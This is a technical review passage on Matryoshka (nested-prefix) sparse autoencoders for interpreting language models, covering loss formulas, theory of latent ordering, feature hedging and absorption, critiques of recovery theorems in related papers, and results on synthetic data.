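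$$\lambda \cdot \frac{2}{L_0^\star}\,\big(\lVert f(x) \rVert_0 - L_0^\star\big)^2$$

where $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$ is the number of active latents on the input and $L_0^\star$ is the target. Above the target, the penalty pushes the number down, and below it, the penalty pushes the number up. This does the job of Nabeshima's controller within the loss itself. With a target of 50, an input with 62 or 63 active latents has about the same pressure to drop one as under a plain penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, and an input with 100 has about four times as much. McDougall and colleagues describe the two pressures as roughly equal at twice the target, which does not follow from the formula as they print it.

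The square also affects how much the number of active latents can vary between tokens. If training applies the formula to each input separately, as written, the average penalty depends on both the variance of the count and the gap between its mean and the target. The variance term pushes every token towards the same number of active latents, much as TopK does. If training averages the count over the batch before squaring, the count can vary freely between tokens, as it does under BatchTopK. The technical report doesn't specify which the code does.

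Later latents can still affect early ones under this penalty, but only through training; within a single forward pass, no latent can deactivate another. When the total number of active latents is above the target, the penalty for being active rises for all latents, and their thresholds and encoder weights adjust over many steps.

McDougall and colleagues add a second penalty on latents that fire very often. An aggressive version eliminated every latent that was active on more than 10% of tokens. The penalty works against nested training's tendency to favour broadly useful latents in the first levels. Under the aggressive version, a feature present on 30% of tokens could not have a single latent that fires on all those tokens, however early the latent's position.

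Neither McDougall and colleagues nor the announcement gives the prefix lengths or level weights. The model card for one of the releases, Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, lists dictionaries of about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and one million latents and target L0 ranges of 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150, but no prefixes. Bolik and colleagues, who used these dictionaries, give a weighted sum of prefix losses with an L1 penalty in each level, and label the dictionaries "Matryoshka BatchTopK JumpReLU". The technical report, however, describes an L0 penalty, and says that the single-layer autoencoders generally use JumpReLU, while BatchTopK was typical for the multi-layer models. The formula from Bolik and colleagues is therefore better read as a general account of Matryoshka training than as a description of Google DeepMind's method.

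It is also unclear whether the L0 penalty applies in every level or once to the full dictionary, and this affects the thresholds. For a latent at right angles to the others, with a plain penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, an activation of $z$ removes $z^2$ from the error of each of the $q$ levels that contain the latent. With one penalty for the whole dictionary, activating the latent lowers the loss when $qz^2 > \lambda$, so the best threshold is $\sqrt{\lambda/q}$. A latent in five levels would then have less than half the threshold of a latent in one level. If every level has its own penalty, both latents have a threshold of $\sqrt{\lambda}$.

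McDougall and colleagues did use prefixes of these dictionaries to initialize crosscoders, which are autoencoders that read several layers of the language model together. They took a prefix from each layer's dictionary because Matryoshka training should put the most useful latents first. Joining these prefixes produced duplicates, since different layers often had latents for roughly the same concept. They therefore went through the layers in order and, for each latent they chose, excluded the most similar latent in each later layer. They started the crosscoder with a high L0 target, based on the sum of the single-layer values, and lowered it to its final value over 50,000 steps.

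### Nesting the number of active latents

Some related losses also sum several reconstruction errors, but these errors differ in the number of active latents K, not in which part of the dictionary they use. Gao and colleagues introduced one of them, Multi-TopK, because a dictionary trained with TopK at a given K reconstructs poorly if a user later keeps many more than K latents. The error falls slightly just past K and then rises substantially. Multi-TopK, for example $\mathcal{L}(K) + \mathcal{L}(4K)/8$, makes the reconstruction improve steadily as more latents become active, but slightly raises the error at K itself. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) extends the idea to every number of active latents up to a maximum K with its HierarchicalTopK loss.

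Both families include models called "Matryoshka" SAEs. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) uses the name for a model that analyses CLIP, a network that represents images and text in a shared space. Its loss applies TopK to the full dictionary with K set to increasing powers of 2, then sums the weighted errors. At inference, a user can choose any K or drop TopK and keep all positive activations. With equal weights, about 25% of the latents were active per image and the reconstruction left 0.2% of the variance unexplained. Weights that favour small K reduced the active share to 17% and raised the unexplained variance to 0.7%.

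None of these losses puts the dictionary in any order. In the earlier example with activations 3, 2 and 1, the summed prefix loss was 6 in that order and 22 in reverse. If the levels instead keep the top one, two and three activations, the errors are 5, 1 and 0, which add up to 6 in both cases because TopK selects the largest activations wherever they are stored. Shuffling the whole dictionary would leave such a loss unchanged on every input.

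Nesting over K also favours absorption, whereas an index prefix that contains the parent latent but not the child discourages it. On the input $p + c$, a level with K = 1 can use only one latent. Its error is 1 if the parent latent writes $p$ and the child latent writes $c$, but 0 if the child latent writes $c + p$ and the parent latent is off. A level with K = 2 reconstructs the input exactly either way, so the summed loss is lower with full absorption.

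*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes dictionaries trained with TopK alone, reorders their latents after training, and measures the error when only the first G remain. The formula fitted to dictionaries of about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents has separate terms for G and K and an interaction term. In this formula, keeping more latents helps more when K is larger.

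## What theory says about the order of latents

Any order among the latents has to come from the reconstruction errors. When the latents' directions are at right angles, a short calculation gives the order with the lowest loss. The order is harder to work out when features are correlated, because the short prefixes then also change what the latents represent.

### The cost of leaving a latent out

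Take a dictionary whose decoder directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and which reconstructs every input exactly. As in the earlier three-latent example, a prefix's squared error is the sum of the squared activations it leaves out. Averaging over inputs and adding up the weighted levels gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \sum_{k} W(k)\,\mathbb{E}[f_k(x)^2], \qquad W(k) = \sum_{i:\, m_i < k} w_i$$

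Here $W(k)$ is the total weight of the prefixes that end before position $k$ and so omit the latent there. It is zero in the first block and never decreases as $k$ increases. The latent at position $k$ therefore adds its mean squared activation times $W(k)$ to the loss.

If a latent at position $j$ has a smaller mean squared activation than a latent at a later position $k$, swapping them lowers the loss by $W(k) - W(j)$ times the difference in mean squared activation. No such swap remains when the latents are in decreasing order of mean squared activation, so that order has the lowest loss.

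A latent's mean squared activation is the share of inputs on which it is active times its average squared activation on those inputs. For example, a latent that is active on 30% of tokens with an activation of 1 has a mean squared activation of 0.3. One that is active on 2% of tokens with an activation of 5 has a mean squared activation of 0.5, so it belongs earlier in the order even though it is active 15 times less often.

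Generality affects the order only through frequency and activation. A parent feature is at least as frequent as its child, so if both have the same activation, the parent comes first. If the parent is present on 40% of inputs and the child on 10%, the child comes first once its activation is more than twice the parent's. For example, if the parent's activation is 1 and the child's is 3, a one-latent prefix has an error of 0.4 with the child latent first and 0.9 with the parent latent first. The error falls to 0.3 if the child latent's decoder also includes the parent's direction and the parent latent stays off when the child is present. The loss therefore favours absorption in this case, as it does whenever a prefix contains the child latent but not the parent latent.

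Two features of real dictionaries change this calculation:

- **The bias.** At every level, the bias can supply a feature that is nearly always present. A feature with an activation of 1 on 95% of inputs costs only 0.05 to leave out, because the bias can write it everywhere and be wrong on the other 5%. A feature with the same activation on 10% of inputs costs about 0.1.
- **Overlapping directions.** A dictionary with more latents than the activation vector has numbers cannot have all its directions at right angles. If two latents point in similar directions and are often active together, a prefix that misses both has a larger error than the sum of their separate costs. The value of a latent then depends on which others the prefix already contains.

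### How firmly the prefixes set the order

With fixed prefixes, $W(k)$ changes only at the block boundaries. In the 65,536-latent dictionary of Bussmann and colleagues, it is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the five blocks. The loss sorts latents into these blocks by mean squared activation but does not determine their order within each block.

With Nabeshima's random prefixes, $W(k)$ rises at every position, but most of the rise comes at the start of the dictionary, where most sampled prefixes end. With 25,000 latents and an exponent of 0.5, swapping the latents at positions 100 and 101 changes the loss by about 0.0045 times the difference between their mean squared activations. At positions 10,000 and 10,001, that factor is about a thousand times smaller. The order is therefore strict in principle, but the loss barely enforces it beyond the first few hundred latents. The fixed prefixes separate positions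 10,000 and 20,000 much more strongly, since $W$ differs by 1 between them, compared with 0.027 for the random prefixes.

### The linear case

Rippel, Gelbart and Adams proved their nested dropout result for a linear autoencoder with orthonormal decoder directions, no sparsity rule and activations that can be negative. As Wang and colleagues restate it, minimizing the ordinary reconstruction loss finds the subspace that contains the most variance but leaves the directions within it undetermined. If every prefix length has a positive probability, minimizing the nested loss also determines the directions, which are the principal components in decreasing order of variance.

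For example, suppose two-dimensional data has a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along the other. Two orthonormal latents reconstruct the data exactly however they are rotated. If the first latent is at an angle $\theta$ to the high-variance axis, a prefix containing only that latent has an average error of $1 + 3\sin^2\theta$. This error is lowest when the first latent lies on the high-variance axis, and the second latent must then lie on the other axis.

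In general, the best subspace of dimension $\ell$ is the span of the first $\ell$ principal components, and each of these subspaces contains the smaller ones. A single dictionary can therefore give every prefix its lowest possible error. The loss determines each direction only up to sign, and only if the components have distinct variances, because components with equal variance can be rotated into each other without changing the loss. If the loss uses only a few prefix lengths, the directions within a block can also be rotated without changing it.

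Sparse autoencoders lose this guarantee for two reasons. The first is that training can get stuck with the latents in the wrong order. Suppose that features $a$ and $b$ never occur together, that $a$ has the larger mean squared activation, and that the first latent has learned $b$. In a linear autoencoder, rotating this latent slightly towards $a$ gives it a small activation on inputs that contain $a$. This reduces the error on those inputs by more than it increases the error on inputs that contain $b$, so training keeps rotating the latent until it reaches $a$. Under BatchTopK, the small activation falls below the batch's cut-off and becomes zero, so the rotation only adds error and the wrong order is a local minimum. An L1 penalty has a similar effect, because the penalty grows in proportion to the small activation while the reduction in error grows with its square.

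The second reason is that features can be correlated, whereas principal components are uncorrelated by construction. A parent feature is present whenever its child is, so the best direction for the parent latent differs between levels.

### A parent and a child in a one-latent prefix

In this example, the parent direction $p$ and the child direction $c$ are orthogonal unit vectors. An input is $p$ with probability 0.3, $p + c$ with probability 0.1, and zero otherwise. The prefix contains one latent, and the bias is zero. The table compares three choices for that latent.

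| The latent | Error on $p$ | Error on $p + c$ | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on $p$ only, because a later latent has absorbed the child's inputs | 0 | 2 | 0.200 |
| Active on both, writing only $p$ | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Active on both, with its direction tilted 16.8° towards $c$ | 0.084 | 0.445 | 0.070 |

Absorption has twice the error of the clean solution, so this prefix pushes the parent latent to stay active on the child's inputs. However, the tilted latent has a lower error than the clean one, so the prefix also pushes the parent latent away from the true parent direction.

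To find the best tilt, let the latent have the direction $\cos\theta\,p + \sin\theta\,c$ and an activation equal to the input's projection onto it. The squared error is $\sin^2\theta$ on $p$ and $1 - \sin 2\theta$ on $p + c$. The average is therefore

$$0.3\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

Near $\theta = 0$, the first term grows with the square of the angle, while the second falls in proportion to the angle. A small enough tilt therefore lowers the error, however rarely the child occurs. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\tan 2\theta = 2 \times 0.1/0.3$, so $\theta$ is 16.8°. At this angle, the latent points along the first principal direction of the data, computed without subtracting the mean.

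A bias fitted to this prefix barely changes the result. The best angle becomes 19.3° and the error 0.069.

This is hedging, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) identified in *Feature Hedging* as a general problem in narrow sparse autoencoders. They calculated the loss of a one-latent autoencoder with the same probabilities and found its minimum at a mixture of the two directions. The minimum was still a mixture when they swapped the probabilities so that the child was present on most of the parent's inputs. The formula then gives an angle of 40.3°, close to the 45° of $p + c$.

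The sparsity penalty does not prevent hedging here. The tilted latent is active on exactly the same inputs as the clean one, so L0 stays the same. Chanin and colleagues found that an L1 coefficient of 0.1 did not move the minimum. With the probabilities in the table, that coefficient would change the best angle by less than 0.2°, which would be hard to see on a plot.

The formula also fits a trained autoencoder. The parent feature occurred alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%. The predicted child component is 0.24 times the parent component, and the ratio in the trained latent was about a quarter in both the encoder and the decoder.

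Hedging requires only a correlation between features, not a strict hierarchy. The bias accounts for the average amount of a missing feature. The feature then adds a positive component to a latent if it is more common than usual when that latent is active, and a negative component if it is less common. A missing feature that is independent of the latent affects only the bias.

Absorption comes from the sparsity rule and requires latents for both the parent and child features. It changes the parent latent's encoder but not its decoder direction. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error when a feature has no latent, and it changes the encoder and the decoder in the same way. Chanin and colleagues note that hedging adds a positive child component to the parent latent's encoder, while absorption adds a negative one. They try to balance the two with level weights, as a later section describes.

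### The later levels limit the tilt

In a full Matryoshka dictionary, the levels that contain the child latent limit how far the parent latent tilts. Suppose that $u$ levels contain only the parent latent and $v$ levels contain both. Let the child latent write the direction at right angles to the tilted parent latent. The larger levels then reconstruct $p + c$ exactly. On $p$ alone, removing the unwanted child component would require a negative activation, which the autoencoder cannot produce, so these levels keep an error of $\sin^2\theta$. The summed loss is

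$$0.3\,(u+v)\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,u\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

and the best angle satisfies

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2 \times 0.1}{0.3}\cdot\frac{u}{u+v}$$

With one level of each kind, the tilt is 9.2°. With five equally weighted levels, it is 3.8° if the child latent is in the second block and 14.0° if it is in the last. The $u$ levels that cause this tilt also penalize absorption, so having more levels between a parent and its child protects better against absorption but increases hedging. At the loss minimum, the child latent's direction also contains a small negative parent component, whereas absorption produces a positive one.

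### The recovery theorem for Ordered SAEs

Wang and colleagues extend the nested loss to every prefix length. Their Ordered SAE applies TopK to the whole dictionary and then computes the loss

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{N} p(\ell)\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}_{(\ell)} \rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the size of the dictionary and every $p(\ell)$ is positive. $W(k)$ then rises at every position, so the loss no longer treats any two positions as interchangeable. Late latents receive little gradient, so for the synthetic experiments training freezes the latents one at a time, starting with the first, and continues with the rest.

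The aim is to make separate training runs agree, since two ordinary autoencoders that learn identical latents may still number them differently.

According to the paper's theorem, any global minimum of the loss has the true directions, activations and order. The theorem assumes that the data come from a true dictionary of unit-length directions, that each input combines at most K of them with non-negative activations, and that the true features are listed from most to least frequent. It also assumes that the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, is more than 2K. This ensures that no input has two different codes with at most K active entries, because the difference between two such codes would give a dependent set of at most 2K directions.

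The proof has two steps:

1. A lemma says that any minimum of the nested loss also minimises the error of the full dictionary. Because the true dictionary reconstructs the data exactly, the full error at the minimum must be zero.
2. Uniqueness under the spark condition then leaves only the order of the latents undecided, and the frequency ranking settles it.

The parent and child data above are a counterexample that does not appear in the paper. The two directions in the true dictionary are at right angles, so they are linearly independent and the spark condition holds. The activations are non-negative, and the parent is more frequent than the child. Because $K$ and $N$ are both 2, the example also avoids a discrepancy in the paper, where the loss formula runs over prefix lengths up to the number of active latents but the proof runs over the whole dictionary.

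With a weight of 1 on each of the two levels, the true dictionary has a summed loss of 0.100. All of it comes from the first level, which misses the child on 10% of inputs. Now tilt the first latent so that its child component is 0.145 times its parent component, an angle of about 8°, and leave the second latent on $c$. The losses are as follows:

- On $p$ alone, the first latent leaves a squared error of 0.0206 in each level. This contributes $0.3 \times 2 \times 0.0206 = 0.0124$.
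- On $p + c$, the first latent writes $p + 0.145c$ and the second adds $0.855c$. The full reconstruction is exact, and the first level's error is $0.855^2 = 0.731$. This contributes $0.1 \times 0.731 = 0.0731$.

The total of 0.0855 is lower than the true dictionary's 0.100, so the true dictionary does not minimize the loss. Letting the second latent's direction change as well lowers the loss to 0.0838, at the 9.2° tilt found above. If negative activations were also allowed, the second latent could correct the error on $p$, and the loss would fall to 0.070, the value for the principal components.

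The mistake is in the lemma's proof by contradiction. The proof supposes that a minimum leaves some error in the full reconstruction, multiplies the error on each input by the last latent's activation, and sums the results. It then assumes that this sum is a nonzero vector and uses it to adjust the last latent's direction and lower the error. In the example, the sum is zero because the last latent, which is the second, is active only on $p + c$, where the error is zero. The only error is on $p$ alone, where that latent is inactive. Adjusting its direction therefore cannot lower the error, and the contradiction does not follow.

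The problem extends beyond this example. If we take any true dictionary, keep all the activations fixed, and tilt the first latent slightly towards a later feature that sometimes occurs with it, the full dictionary's error grows with the square of the tilt, but the error of every prefix without that feature falls in proportion to the tilt. Some small tilt therefore lowers the loss unless the contributions from all the later features cancel. They don't cancel in the paper's synthetic data either, because each active feature's size is the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero, so the product of two features that occur together is positive on average.

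The second step has a separate problem, because the loss does not sort features by frequency. Suppose two orthogonal features never occur together, and one has an activation of 1 on 30% of inputs while the other has an activation of 2 on 10%. The one-latent prefix has an error of 0.4 if the more frequent feature comes first and 0.3 if the rarer one does. So even with the correct features, the order that minimizes the loss is the reverse of the one the theorem predicts. Sorting by frequency is correct when all features have the same mean squared activation while active, as they do in the paper's synthetic data.

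Despite these objections, the loss still gives an incentive to order the latents, because it distinguishes every position. However, the claim that its minimum is the true dictionary does not hold. In trained toy models, Ordered SAEs recovered the known features and their order better than the Matryoshka baselines, but not exactly.

### Errors in a shared prefix

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE++*, present a different theoretical objection to nested prefixes. Every later level reuses the early latents, so an unhelpful early latent affects many levels. Instead of using prefixes, they train a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, which groups specific latents under more general ones. They designed this method to find visual concepts in language models that also process images.

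The theorem replaces the autoencoder with a simpler linear model whose decoder directions are orthonormal. Each level reconstructs an input by projecting it onto the span of its prefix. Each level also has a target subspace of the same dimension, which contains the meaningful directions the prefix should capture. A level's mismatch is the squared distance between the projection matrices onto these two subspaces. It is zero when the subspaces coincide and twice their dimension when they are orthogonal.

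A nuisance direction helps reconstruction but is orthogonal to every target subspace. If a prefix contains one, it has one fewer dimension in common with its target, which adds at least 2 to its mismatch. The total over all levels is therefore at least

$$2\sum_{i} C(p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the position of nuisance direction $i$, and $C(p_i)$ is the number of levels whose prefix includes that position. With five levels, a nuisance direction in the first block adds at least 10 to the total, and one in the last block adds at least 2.

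The theorem takes the nuisance directions and their positions as given. By the ordering argument, they might come early because a direction with a large mean squared activation belongs in the first block whether or not people can interpret it. The size of the effect is less clear. In a prefix of 100 directions, the mismatch can be as large as 200, and one nuisance direction adds 2, or 1% of that maximum.

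The second part of the theorem compares Matryoshka autoencoders with SAE++ after dividing each nuisance direction's error by the number of levels that reuse it. Each nuisance direction then contributes exactly 2, and each wrongly assigned latent in SAE++ contributes at most 2, so SAE++ is equal or better when the numbers of errors are equal. However, the division removes the repeated counting identified in the first part. The remaining difference comes from the assumptions, because a nuisance direction is orthogonal to its target by definition, while an SAE++ error can be any size up to the maximum. The proof also assumes that a meaningful direction is available to replace each nuisance direction. This always holds, since a target subspace of dimension $m$ contains a direction orthogonal to the $m - 1$ directions that remain. Zhao and colleagues say that the theorem is not a general claim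 about how Matryoshka autoencoders train.

Their experiments measure how similar the specific latents in each group are, judged by the images that activate them. SAE++ had the highest average score in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. The Matryoshka baseline was usually second, and it trailed SAE++ by between 0.005 (0.978 against 0.983) and 0.519 (0.461 against 0.980). SAE++ learns its groups during training, while the experimenters built the Matryoshka groups afterwards from latents that were active together. When they applied the same clustering method to every dictionary, SAE++ still had the highest score in the four settings they tested. These results support SAE++ as a way of grouping latents, but the experiments do not test whether nuisance directions at the start of a Matryoshka dictionary cause its lower scores.

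### A threshold for keeping the children

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, ask when a sparse dictionary should represent a family of related concepts, such as fruit and its kinds, with one shared direction. In their model, each of $G$ children has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$. The children share the parent direction $v$, the residuals $r_i$ are orthonormal and orthogonal to $v$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the differences between children. Each child is present independently with the same probability. The loss for a code is its squared error plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent.

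If $g$ children are present, a dictionary with one latent per child reconstructs the input exactly and costs $\lambda g$. A dictionary with only the parent latent misses the residuals and costs $\alpha^2 g + \lambda$. The parent alone is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 g}{g - 1}$$

Zhang and colleagues call the parent-only solution "parent absorption". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and their co-authors defined absorption differently, as specific latents taking over inputs from a general one. The child-only dictionary is closer to that earlier meaning, because each child latent contains the parent direction and no separate parent latent fires.

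The proposition on Matryoshka training assumes that the smallest level holds the first latent to the parent direction $v$. The dictionary then always has a parent latent, and the only remaining decision is whether to activate a latent for each residual. Activating one adds $\lambda$ to the loss and removes $\alpha^2$, so the threshold for $\lambda$ is $\alpha^2$, however many children are present. With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$ and two children present, the threshold falls from 0.5 in an ordinary dictionary to 0.25. For $\lambda$ between these values, a Matryoshka dictionary would drop the details of the children that an ordinary dictionary would keep.

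The appendix states that the condition does not follow from the training objective and needs a further assumption about centring, symmetry or optimisation. It also states that a one-latent prefix should maximise the average absolute projection of the inputs, but with a squared-error loss it should maximise the average squared projection. With that correction, the best first latent can be calculated exactly for the model, and it points along the average of the child directions, $v + \frac{\alpha}{G}\sum_i r_i$. The tangent of its angle to $v$ is $\alpha/\sqrt{G}$, so for eight children and $\alpha^2 = 0.25$ the angle is 10°. Subtracting the mean from the data does not change this direction, so centring alone would not satisfy the condition, although residuals with random signs would.

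This tilt is another case of hedging, and it lowers the threshold. The first latent writes a small amount of every residual, including those of absent children. If later latents write the residuals exactly, activating one for a child that is present reduces the reconstruction error by $\alpha^2(1 - g/G)^2$ instead of $\alpha^2$. With two of eight children present, the threshold falls from 0.25 to 0.14. The proposition still correctly predicts a lower threshold, but its exact value no longer holds.

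*HiPACE* gives stronger evidence for the ordinary threshold than for the Matryoshka one. The predicted threshold was within 15% of the observed one in all 30 synthetic settings. That test compared the losses of the two strategies on samples from the model, so it checks the calculation and the use of the most common value of $g$, but not whether training finds the strategy with the lower loss. Trained TopK autoencoders changed strategy within one step of the predicted sparsity budget in 12 of 16 settings.

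Zhang and colleagues' tests on a real language model, Pythia-160m, used public TopK dictionaries, not Matryoshka ones. Their preregistered measure failed, with a correlation of +0.41 when they had required −0.6 or lower. They then developed another measure on one set of word families and applied it unchanged to a new set, where the correlations were −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. Those results bear on how dictionaries represent families in general, but the effect of the nested loss on the threshold still depends on the condition about the first latent.

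## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

An experimenter makes synthetic data by choosing a set of directions as features, setting how often each one occurs and which ones occur together, and adding up the directions present to form each input. After training, the experimenter can compare each latent with the true features to observe absorption and hedging directly.

Experiments on synthetic data assume that concepts are directions, and they rely on the experimenter's guesses about how frequent and how hierarchical real features are. Failure on such data is therefore stronger evidence than success. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, call their benchmark a lower-bound test because a design that cannot recover features constructed as linear directions is unlikely to work on a real model.

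### The feature tree

Bussmann and colleagues built a tree of 20 features, each with its own direction in a 20-dimensional space. The root of the tree is always present and does not count as a feature. Each feature can occur only when its parent does, with a fixed probability for each branch, and an average input contains 1.2338 features. They trained an ordinary autoencoder and a Matryoshka autoencoder on this data, each with 20 latents, for 40,000 steps on batches of 200 inputs. The Matryoshka version used ten random prefixes per batch, an L1 penalty at every level, and Nabeshima's L0 controller set to the data's average of 1.2338.

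In the ordinary autoencoder, the parent latent did not fire when one of its children was present, and the child latents' decoder directions overlapped heavily with the parent feature. In the Matryoshka autoencoder, parent latents stayed active whichever child was present, and each decoder direction matched one feature and overlapped only slightly with the others. The appendix lists the L0 controller only for the Matryoshka version and gives no penalty strength for the ordinary one. A difference in sparsity control probably doesn't explain why the ordinary autoencoder's parent latent failed to fire, since absorption lowers the loss at any positive L1 penalty.

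The tree is an easy test for two reasons. First, all the features have the same size when present, so a parent's mean squared activation is never smaller than its child's, and the parent comes first by the ordering argument in the previous section. Second, the dictionary is so small that prefixes often separate neighbouring latents. With 20 latents and a Pareto exponent of 0.5, a sampled prefix ends between positions 10 and 11 about once in six batches, and between positions 19 and 20 about once in 15. In a dictionary of 25,000 latents, prefixes sampled the same way rarely separate neighbours.

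Even so, nested training sometimes failed. Nabeshima ran an earlier version of the experiment with orthogonal features in a 30-dimensional space, and reported that the Matryoshka autoencoder learned the true features on most runs. In the others, a few latents, usually just one, got stuck in a bad state, as one would expect if the loss has local minima.

### Leftover mixing

Small, regular overlaps remained after nested training. Parent latents contained a little of each child feature, and each child latent contained a small negative amount of its siblings. Parent latents also fired slightly more strongly when a child was present, so hedging outweighed any absorption the sparsity penalty still allowed.

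One possible cause was the random sampling, since many batches lack a given short prefix. Nabeshima tested this by training with every prefix in every batch, and the same mixing appeared in the better of two runs. In the other run, the dictionary missed one feature entirely.

Nabeshima attributed this to the effect that later work named hedging, acting through the short prefixes. The parent latent adds a little of every child feature to the reconstruction whenever it fires, and a child latent has to cancel the part that belongs to siblings that are absent from the input. This doesn't explain why the child latents have a very small negative parent component, but the two-feature calculation in the previous section does. A parent latent tilted 9.2° towards its child feature has an activation of 1.15 on an input that contains both features, so it adds 1.13 units of the parent feature instead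 of 1, and the child latent has to remove the excess.

Another participant in the online discussion of these results tested a simpler case with one parent and two child features, all of size 1 and at right angles to each other, using two fixed prefixes of one and three latents. The same pattern appeared, so it does not depend on sampling prefixes. It also appeared in an ordinary autoencoder with a single latent, whose direction was the parent feature plus weaker amounts of both children, so the mixing does not depend on nesting either.

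Nabeshima was not sure that this counts as a mistake. If each child occurs on 40% of the parent's inputs and the two never occur together, the data form three clusters with high cosine similarity to one another (cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles). A latent for "one of these three clusters" would naturally point between them. Without a bias, the best direction for a single latent on such data has a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the parent and 0.36 with each child. The other participant replied that an autoencoder ought to recover the true features at least in toy data, where they are known, and that results on language models are hard to trust if it can't. The two disagree about what a general latent should be, and more accurate experiments would not settle that.

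### One latent and two features

Chanin and colleagues studied the one-latent case systematically. Their data have two features, A and B, which are orthogonal unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space. Feature A is present in 25% of inputs, and the experiments vary how often B occurs with and without A.

The account of hedging in the previous section gives a prediction for each case. If the latent fires with an activation of 1 exactly when A is present, and training also fits the bias, the latent's direction should contain B in an amount equal to the increase in B's probability when A is present.

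| Relation between A and B | B when A is present | B when A is absent | Predicted B in the latent | Trained latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | A alone |
| B is a child of A | 20% | 0% | +0.2 | Positive, about a quarter of the A component |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | +0.1 | Positive with a weak L1 penalty, A alone with a strong one |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | Negative |

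Raising the L1 penalty removed the mixing only for the positive correlation. In that case, a latent that contains some of B also fires weakly on inputs that contain B alone, which adds to the L1 loss. The mixing remained at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but disappeared at 0.1. A higher coefficient did not help with the negative correlation or the child feature, because a negative component never makes the latent fire more often. When Chanin and colleagues gave the autoencoder two latents, it recovered both features perfectly for both correlations, even at a coefficient of 0.001.

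With independent features, the latent contained none of B, but the bias contained B at a strength of 0.2, which is B's frequency. In nested training, all levels share one bias. A prefix without a latent for B does best with a bias of 0.2, whereas the full dictionary does best with none. With one level of each kind, the compromise is a bias of 0.11, so the full dictionary adds some of B to its reconstructions of inputs that do not contain it. A nested loss therefore slightly distorts even uncorrelated features.

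### Does one level per latent recover the order?

Wang and colleagues tested whether training also puts the features in the right order. They used 100 random directions in an 80-dimensional space as features and generated 100,000 inputs, each containing five features. They sampled feature $j$ with weight proportional to $j^{-1.2}$, so some features occurred much more often than others. They compared an ordinary TopK autoencoder, Matryoshka autoencoders with five fixed or five random prefixes, and their Ordered SAE, which uses every prefix length.

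To score a trained dictionary, they paired each latent with one true feature so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. This average measures recovery. Orderedness is then the rank correlation between the positions of the pairs:

$$\mathrm{Ord} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{j=1}^{N}(j - \mu(j))^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where $\mu(j)$ is the position of the feature paired with latent $j$ and $N$ is the number of latents. It is 1 for identical orders and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The results are averages over ten random seeds, with standard deviations for orderedness in brackets.

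| Design | Recovery | Orderedness | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.479 | 0.016 (0.128) | 0.0257 |
| Matryoshka, fixed prefixes | 0.502 | 0.119 (0.673) | 0.0339 |
| Matryoshka, random prefixes | 0.480 | 0.054 (0.076) | 0.0309 |
| Ordered SAE | 0.814 | 0.734 (0.076) | 0.0073 |

The standard deviation of 0.673 for fixed prefixes probably has a misplaced decimal point. Random orderings of 100 items have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the other rows all have values near or below that. If the true value is 0.067, fixed prefixes produced a small but real amount of order. If 0.673 is correct, 0.119 can't be distinguished from zero with ten runs.

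An orderedness of 0.119 is surprisingly low. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak ordering of Matryoshka autoencoders to the lack of order within blocks, but that can explain only a small part of it. If training had sorted the features correctly into five blocks of 20 and left the order inside each block random, orderedness would be about 0.96. With the block proportions that Bussmann and colleagues used for their main dictionary, it would still be about 0.83. Poor feature recovery seems to be a more basic problem. The average cosine similarity is about 0.5, so many latents match no feature well, and their positions are a poor guide to the order of the features.

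The training schedule is another reason for caution. The results in the table use unit sweeping, which freezes the latents one at a time. This schedule itself imposes an order, and Wang and colleagues say that it improved both recovery and ordering. They do not report the same experiment without it, so the results don't separate the effect of the loss from that of the schedule. The reconstruction errors also suggest that training went badly for the other designs. An ordinary autoencoder could represent any dictionary that the Ordered SAE learned, yet the ordinary autoencoder's error was more than three times as high. This surprised Wang and colleagues, who ran a second experiment as a check.

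That experiment used 32 features in a 16-dimensional space, with three present on each of 50,000 inputs, and varied how unequal the feature frequencies were. When the frequencies were nearly equal, the Ordered SAE, TopK and Matryoshka all scored around 0.9 on recovery. The Ordered SAE had an orderedness of about 0.5 there, and it stayed positive as the frequencies became more unequal. This trend is odd, because one would expect the order to be clearest when the frequencies differ most. The Ordered SAE lost its reconstruction advantage and had a higher error than the TopK and ordinary autoencoders. Wang and colleagues mention unit sweeping as a possible improvement, which suggests that they did not use it here. If so, the ordering does not depend entirely on the schedule, but the large improvements in recovery and error might. The level weights also followed the known frequency distribution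 of the data, which nobody has for a language model.

Wang and colleagues found that the usual squared error tracked recovery poorly in this second experiment, because rare features contribute little to it. They propose a measure that weights all features equally. For each feature, they take the inputs that contain it and divide the squared error in the feature's contribution by the contribution's squared size, then average these ratios over all features. This measure tracked recovery much better across designs.

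### A larger benchmark

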